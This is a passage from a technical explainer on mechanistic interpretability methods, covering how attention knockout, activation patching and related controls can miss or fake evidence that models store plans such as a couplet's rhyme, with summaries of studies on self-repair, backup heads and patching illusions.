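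At the shape word, the model also stores which panels match the question, but it searches for them again at the comma. The researchers patched the shape word with information from a source picture whose matching panels were different, and the next answer changed in 21.0% of cases. This rose to 64.5% when only the gaze heads could attend from the comma to the picture, and to 96.8% when the last answer and the comma also read the source picture's keys. Patching the stored information alone thus had a small effect, mainly because the model could recompute it from the original picture at the comma. The near-zero effects of newline patches in Qwen3 and Llama could have a similar explanation.

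The model depends on the shape word more for some decisions than for others. When no later token could read that word, the model still gave the right second letter in 66.4% of cases, but it failed to stop after a finished list in 99.8%.

Some information has no backup. When the prompt added "List them from right to left", 16 heads in layers 18 to 23 read this instruction, and they were both necessary and sufficient for the model to follow it. Blocking those heads from the instruction made the model return to left-to-right order in 98.4% of lists. When all the other heads were blocked instead, the model still worked from right to left in 98.4% of lists.

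The model doesn't seem to store a complete order for the list, although Gandikota and colleagues describe all this as a plan. At the shape word, it marks the four matching panels almost equally, then selects one at a time. Its mistakes on longer strips fit this account. When it skipped a panel, it had usually kept track of its position but selected the wrong next panel. A probe could still read its last position from the comma in 92.1% of skips, compared with 97.5% of correct answers. The gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4% of skips, compared with 95.6% of correct answers.

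### Other models, prompts and pictures

The relay heads exist in the 2-, 4- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model too, but blocking them has very different effects. The researchers searched for the heads separately in each version.

| Model | Answer moves when relay heads get changed values | Answer kept when relay heads can't read the text | Answer kept when no later token can read the shape word |
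|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 84.5% | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| 4B | 95.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% |
| 8B | 89.0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |
| 32B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 31.0% |

In the 32B model, changing what the relay heads read usually redirects the answer, but blocking these heads does no harm. The model still depends on the shape word, so other heads must be able to get the information from it.

Knockout and patching also gave conflicting results in some of the five models from other developers. All five lost 69 to 80% of their answers when later tokens were blocked from reading the shape word. But in Gemma-3-12B and Idefics3-8B, replacing the colon's whole state transferred the location in only 30.5% and 38.5% of cases at the best layer (chance is 25%). These models may hold the location across several tokens. They may also use the shape's name more than a stored location, which would fit the knockout result because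 the block removes access to both.

The position of the stored result also depends on the wording. Gandikota and colleagues tried a prompt in which two more sentences followed the shape word. Patching the binding heads at the shape word moved the answer in 52.0% of cases, and patching them at the following tokens too raised this to 87.0%. In this prompt, the relay heads read the location from the following tokens. Supplying the changed values at those tokens alone moved 67.0% of answers, while supplying them at the shape word alone moved none. A couplet study that tests only the newline could similarly miss a plan the model stored a token or two later.

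The list results don't depend on a picture. With the panels described in words, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its last letter in 72% of cases when the researchers blocked the comma from reading that letter. With ordinary photographs and questions such as "What animals are in this image?", the same block made the model name the same thing again in 79.6% of lists.

### Finding a character's belief

Text-only models can also store a kind of address and use it to answer a later question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

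The model stores tags at each drink word that record the order in which things appeared. The tags at "coffee" mark the second character, the second object and the second drink. When the question is about Carla and the cup, the model builds matching tags for the second character and second object. Attention heads at the final colon use these to retrieve the tag for the second drink, then use that tag to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

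They tested the edge from the colon to the drink with a source story that reversed the two events and changed the drinks. Carla now filled her cup first, with tea. Copying the colon's state from this story into the original had two different effects, depending on the layer:

- In layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was neither run's normal answer. The state had carried the tag for the first drink, and the first drink in the original story was beer.
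- After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. By then the state held the word itself.

The model therefore seems to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56. As with the pictures, the later token first holds a pointer and then the content. The model works out what Carla believes when it reads the question, because the stored information doesn't include a finished statement of her belief.

These patches replaced whole states at the ends of the link, so they are less direct evidence that the colon reads the drink than blocking an edge would be. A further experiment held one route fixed, as path patching does. The order tags start at the characters and objects in the story and feed both the drinks and the question. When Prakash and colleagues changed the tags at their origin, the answer didn't reliably switch, because the tags at the drinks and the question changed together and still matched.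 When they also froze the states at the drinks, only the question's tags changed, and the model chose the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34.

A similar problem appeared when the story said that one character could see the other. Replacing that sentence's state changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing the states of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, changing the answer required both replacements. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to tags that no longer match when only one of the two is replaced. To study what the sentence about seeing contributes, they also used attention knockout to block that sentence from attending to earlier parts of the story. This weakened the effect, but it also made it harder for the model to identify the characters, and they treat their interpretation of the test as speculative.

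### A future move in a chess network

An earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), deleted a single attention edge in the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves. This part is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 heads that treats each of the 64 squares as a token position. Every square can attend to every other, and the network computes its move in one pass, so there are no later tokens and "later" refers only to moves in the game.

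The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker network did not. The first and third moves in each puzzle are the network's, and the second is its opponent's. Information about the third move sat on that move's destination square. The researchers replaced this square's state in layer 10 with its state from a slightly altered board. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the state of the most influential ordinary square lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

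In one head of layer 12, the square where the first move lands often attends to the square where the third move lands. Jenner and colleagues set that one attention weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. They did not rescale the remaining weights after setting one to zero, which avoids self-repair within the head.

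The result applies mainly to puzzles in which the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the set. In the remaining puzzles, deleting the single weight had a smaller effect than deleting all the others, so this head may specialize in sacrifices. Even in the full set, the large effect appeared in only a minority of puzzles, so other heads may also carry the same information.

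A future move can affect the network without determining its choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. It repeated the patching, edge-deletion and probing tests and found similar patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move was still ahead after the last attention step, so the final feedforward layer often overrode it. Steering the network away from its preference for safe play recovered the right move in 71.7%.

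A language model could likewise read "rabbit" from the newline and still end the line with another word because its last layers favoured a more common phrase.

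## What can make these tests give the wrong answer?

A test can miss a plan that later tokens do read, usually because another part of the model compensates for the blocked connection. It can also wrongly indicate that later tokens read a plan, often because the edit has disrupted the model or opened a route that the model doesn't normally use.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2 small's three Name Mover Heads, the model hardly got worse. They repeated path patching on the altered model and found eight other heads that now did the copying. Before the knockout, four of these eight already behaved much like the original three. The other four did different things, such as copying both names equally.

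This is generally called self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often raised the right answer's score more than usual, while feedforward layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

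Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text. They compared the resulting change in the correct token's score with the amount the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

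If a researcher blocks only the few heads that normally fetch a couplet's rhyme from the newline, a backup head could fetch it instead. Blocking the edge in every head and layer prevents this. Later layers could then compensate only by using information from other tokens or by processing the remaining information differently.

When a study blocks only some heads, it can search for backups by removing heads in two stages. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each head $u$ by how much more it matters once a set of main heads $S$ is gone:

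$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

They tested this on the three Name Mover Heads. Removing those heads together with their eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Their score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model and 50% for chance. They also proved that a completely idle backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure that scores heads one at a time in the undamaged model.

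To confirm that these backup heads did the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs. The model's preference for the right name then fell sharply. The same check would work for a couplet if the backups are idle in a normal run, but if they already carry the rhyme, holding them there would preserve it.

### Counterweights and rescaling

Some apparent backups may just be later components that stop cancelling a head's output once the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score for "rabbit", and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons, though different ones responded on different prompts.

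To tell a counterweight from a part that switches on, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turned a signal down gradually instead of deleting it. They used true-or-false questions and edited the one or two neurons that carried much of the answer. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal was normal, at 0 it favoured neither answer, and at −1 it favoured the wrong one. A part that switches on should stay flat and then jump. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

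$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

Here $E$ is the component's contribution to the right answer and $b$ is the part of it that doesn't depend on the edited signal. In four models, 68 of 81 later components had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of the 68 were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues picked components that write words about truth or falsity, so the count doesn't show how common counterweights are in general. But seven of the ten heads they could test in the Mary-and-John task followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

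Other backups may respond to a less direct signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that backup heads in the small model Pythia-410M contributed more when the main retrieval heads were missing altogether, but not when only the direct link from the main heads to the backups was removed. A path patch on that link would therefore not have revealed the backups.

Normalization can also hide a loss. Before making its prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything left grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a token's score $\ell$, where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's own contribution:

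$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

Suppose "rabbit" has a score of 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.51, but rescaling adds back 0.24, so the measured drop is only 0.27. Rescaling has much less effect on the score difference between "rabbit" and "night". If that difference starts at 3 and the head adds nothing to "night", rescaling adds back only 0.06.

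Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The estimates may differ partly because Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between two answers.

Because of these mechanisms, a small drop in the couplet test does not necessarily mean that the head contributes little. In the counterweight example, the head contributes 1.0, but its net effect on the output is 0.3. To find out how much "starving" reads from the newline, researchers should also measure the head's own contribution, with later components and the normalization held at their normal values.

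Layers partly cancel each other's outputs even in an unedited model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer just below. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, they counted an average of 12.4 such corrections at a newline and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Larger outputs also get larger corrections. If a researcher changes what one layer writes at the newline, the next layer may undo some of the change. Replacing the newline's whole state mostly avoids this, because the next layer then starts from a state that another text produced.

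### Blocks that leave a route open

When the target is blocked from reading the plan position, tokens between the two can still pass it a copy of the plan, as they did in the picture task of Gandikota and colleagues. In a couplet, blocking every token of the second line from reading the newline fixes this.

The block may also cover the wrong layers. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer network that answers multiple-choice questions about a text in one pass, without generating any text. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya scores the option at a marker token before it. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name. They then stopped each marker from reading its option's name in different layers.

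| Layers blocked | Model follows the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 12–15 | 56.6% |
| 14–17 | 16.2% |
| 16–19 | 15.0% |
| 18–21 | 51.6% |
| All 28 | 3.8% |

Khan and colleagues had predicted that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network. Blocking layers there changed the result by at most 0.6 points, so anyone who tested only those layers would have concluded that the markers don't read the names. Even layer 16, the most important single layer, accounted for only 41.2 points. Moving a window through the network and then blocking every layer guards against this mistake.

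A working route can look unused when another route outweighs it, as happened in a second version of Laya trained with randomized names. This version followed the misplaced name in only 11.2% of cases, and blocking the name lowered this to 4.7%. But when Khan and colleagues blocked the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the model followed the name in 55.9% of cases. Information from the names was still reaching the markers, but the descriptions normally outweighed it. In Qwen3 or Llama, the rhyme word could be outweighing the newline in the same way.

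The words already written can hide an effect as well. Suppose the forced text "His hunger was like a starving" gives "rabbit" a lead of 3 logits over its only rival, and the newline adds 2 more. Blocking the newline lowers the probability of "rabbit" from 99.3% to 95.3%, which looks small. With neutral words in between, the same loss of 2 logits would lower the probability from 88% to 50%. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the logit difference and repeating the test with neutral text.

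### Plans that change where heads look

Because attribution graphs usually hold attention weights fixed, they miss one kind of plan. If a head at position $i$ sums values $v_j$ with weights $\alpha_{ij}$, a small change earlier in the model alters its output by about

$$\Delta o_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

before the output matrix. The graph keeps the first sum, which covers changes in what the head copies. It leaves out the second, which covers changes in where the head looks.

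Suppose the newline stores a pointer to "grab it" instead of a rhyme. An earlier head carries the pointer into the query at "starving", which makes a later head read "grab it". The graph would show that "grab it" contributed to "rabbit", but not that the newline directed attention there. A researcher would then probably conclude that the model had recomputed the rhyme from "grab it".

In the Mary-and-John task, the S-Inhibition Heads are pointers of this kind. They work mainly by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, so a graph with fixed attention would miss most of their influence. Hanna and Ameisen suspect something similar in Qwen3's couplets. They think features that mark an approaching line end change the queries of the heads that retrieve the rhyme, while features at the end of the first line act through the keys.

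To fix this, researchers can change the suspected plan and let the model recompute its attention. An intervention that freezes attention misses the same effects as the graph. In the earlier one-head example, replacing the query lowered the rhyme signal from 0.90 to 0.20, but the signal would have stayed at 0.90 if the attention weights had been frozen.

### When the newline is an attention sink

The rhyme can also disappear because a block has damaged the model in some other way, which is a particular risk at newlines. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other common models. Strong delimiters can also become attention sinks like this, and a newline is a plausible candidate.

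As with the first token in the earlier example, blocking a newline that serves as a sink makes the head add unwanted content, which can spoil the line. Su and colleagues stress that a sink is defined by a mismatch between how much attention it receives and how little information it supplies, so the newline's high attention weight doesn't show that the head was reading a plan there.

A gentler edit can separate the two explanations. The researcher collects the newline's value vector from many couplets with the same layout but different rhymes, and averages these vectors to get $\bar v$. Substituting $\bar v$ on the edge from "starving", while keeping the attention weight $a$ fixed, changes the head's output by

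$$\Delta o = a(\bar v - v)$$

Replacing a sink's value with its average across poems changes very little, because a sink supplies nearly the same value in every poem ($\bar v \approx v$). If the newline carries a rhyme, averaging removes the rhyme but keeps the information that a new line has begun. In the one-head example, an average rhyme value of 0 would lower the output from 0.90 to 0.30.

Wang and colleagues used averages for a similar reason. Setting a head's output to zero had given them noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its usual output as a constant. They instead averaged each head's output over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names, which removed the information about whom to name but kept the grammar. Rushing and Nanda also advise against setting outputs to zero, because this disturbs the normalization most. For one head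 in Pythia-160M, doing so could raise the right token's score even when the head had been supporting that token.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

Changing one direction within a state can produce the expected output through a pathway that is normally inactive. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. Their simplest case needs only three numbers. Let $x$ be 1 when the poem rhymes with "rabbit" and −1 when it rhymes with "night", and let the state and the output be

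$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third number affects the output. The first records the rhyme, but no later step uses it, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we patch a poem with $x = 1$ from one with $x = -1$, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$. This replaces the sum of the first two numbers and leaves their difference alone, so the state becomes $(0, -1, 1)$. The output is $2 \times (-1) + 1 = -1$, the same as if the rhyme had changed. But the patch produced this output by using the unread first number to set the second to a value it never normally has, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model stores its rhyme along this direction.

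Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in the Mary-and-John task and in factual recall. They checked for such cases by removing the part of the direction that later weights cannot read, then patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second number, which is zero in both poems, so the patch has no effect.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions. They attributed the examples in real models to how the directions were trained and evaluated, though they agreed that the examples were useful. The reply gives a good reason not to dismiss every direction that fails the check, since a model may spread one piece of information over several dimensions. It doesn't change the arithmetic above, in which a patch controls the output through a number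 that is idle in every normal run.

This concern applies most to steering and to injected features, because both add a chosen direction. Replacing a whole state copies a combination that occurs in a real text, which here would be $(-1, 0, -1)$. Both steering and replacing the whole state at the newline changed Gemma 3 27B's rhyme, so this illusion is unlikely to explain that model's results. The evidence for Gemma 2 9B is weaker because it rests on steering. Even the patches through its two heads used outputs saved from a steered run. Replacing the whole newline state in that model would be a useful check.

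### How the choice of heads and prompts can flatter a result

Attention weights are a poor guide to which heads matter. Khan and colleagues compared how much attention each of Laya's 448 heads gave to the option's name with the effect of removing that head. The rank correlation was 0.01, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Attention was more informative about layers, with a correlation of 0.73 across 13 overlapping windows of four layers.

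Ma and Rui ranked heads by attention from the newline to the rhyme word. Their random-head controls showed that the five heads they chose could carry the new rhyme, but a ranking by attention could easily leave out a more important head.

Choosing heads by their measured effects creates a different bias if the final test uses the same prompts. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and none of them affects the rhyme, but chance makes each measured effect vary by about 2 percentage points. The largest apparent effect would typically be about 6.5 points, and it would vanish on new prompts.

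Khan and colleagues therefore chose heads using two sets of questions and tested them on two others. Removing the ten highest-ranked heads lowered name-following on the new questions from 75.0% to 66.9%, while removing ten random heads left it at 73.6%. The heads had some influence, but the drop was much smaller than the 20 points the researchers had predicted.

The choice of couplets can also bias the result. Hanna and Ameisen edited only couplets that the model had already rhymed, but Qwen3-14B rhymes only about 60% of couplets overall. An edit that made it write a different line, without affecting how it rhymes, would probably lower the rhyme rate too. This is another reason to repeat their five-head edit on random attention heads. If editing random heads brought the rate down to 70%, much of the drop would have nothing to do with reading the first line.

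### Controls and what each one catches

The following controls would cover most of these errors in a couplet study.

| Control | How to run it | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | Block heads from the same layers that disturb the output about as much | Damage from blocking any heads |
| Other edges | In the same layers, stop the second line from reading unrelated words | Damage from blocking any attention |
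| Neighbouring token | Block a token next to the newline that receives similar attention | An effect that isn't specific to the newline |
| Held-out prompts | Choose heads on some rhyme families and test them on others | Lucky choices of heads |
| Fluency check | Compare grammar, line length and the probability of ordinary words | General damage to the model's writing |
| Restoration | Keep the block, but put the missing content back | Damage that has nothing to do with that content |

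*Deneb-Vritra* shows why comparing with other edges is useful. Each row below gives the result of blocking a different kind of edge in layers 14 to 17 of the fine-tuned model. The last column gives accuracy when the names were paired with the right descriptions.

| What the marker can't read | Follows a misplaced name | Right with original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 66.9% | 90.3% |
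| Its option's name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Its option's description | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| The other options | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| The question | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| The text | 67.5% | 90.3% |

If blocking attention in these layers were harmful in itself, the results in the last three rows should have changed too. Blocking the description is an even better control because it moved the result in the opposite direction. In the last column, which works like a fluency check, the model could still answer ordinary questions.

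Random heads are a fair comparison only if removing them disturbs the model about as much as removing the real ones. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in damage caused, effect on the output and depth. With these sets, the method found the backups no better than chance, so its success with the real set probably didn't come from general damage to the model.

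Blocking attention to a neighbouring token can be a poor control for blocking attention to the newline. If the newline gets 60% of a head's attention and the comma before it gets 2%, blocking the comma barely tests whether losing that much attention damages the output. The comma may also hold a copy of the rhyme. A newline in unrhymed verse could be a better control, because the head may still use it as an attention sink but no rhyme is due. If blocking that newline makes the lines as odd as blocking the newline does in couplets, the loss of rhyme in couplets is weak evidence of a stored plan.

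Restoring the exact original content on every blocked edge would only undo the block, so a more informative test uses the newline's value from a different poem with the same rhyme. If the rhyme returns while the subject stays the same, the newline probably supplied the rhyme. Khan and colleagues tested restoration by copying states from a run with the original names into the run with misplaced names. Restoring the markers recovered less than 5% of the right option's lead before layer 13, but 70 to 90% at layer 16. Restoring the names worked in the lower layers and lost its effect as the markers finished reading them. These depths agree with the blocking results, even though the two experiments could have failed in different ways.

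A negative result also requires checking that the edit did anything. Khan and colleagues tried to erase the direction that a probe used to find the correct name, and the model's choices stayed the same. But the edit changed the score gap between the relevant options by only 0.11 logits on average, less than the 0.20 from erasing a random direction, so they rightly drew no conclusion from the result. Their attention block passed a similar check. With all the descriptions deleted, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%, which showed that it was removing information the model could use.

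### Errors that remain

These controls don't show whether the newline holds a chosen word or only a sound, and an untested combination of routes can still overturn a result. Wang and colleagues compared their proposed circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random heads or whole groups of heads suggested that the circuit was nearly complete. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two differing by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original preference for "Mary". A couplet study has the same problem because nobody can block every combination of heads, layers and tokens.

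A backup also makes it hard to establish whether the model normally uses the newline. Gradually reducing the newline's contribution, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their neurons, would help. If the model normally uses the newline and nothing fully offsets its signal, the score for "rabbit" should start to fall with the first small reduction. But a full offset would keep the score flat, even if a head at "starving" was reading the newline in every run.
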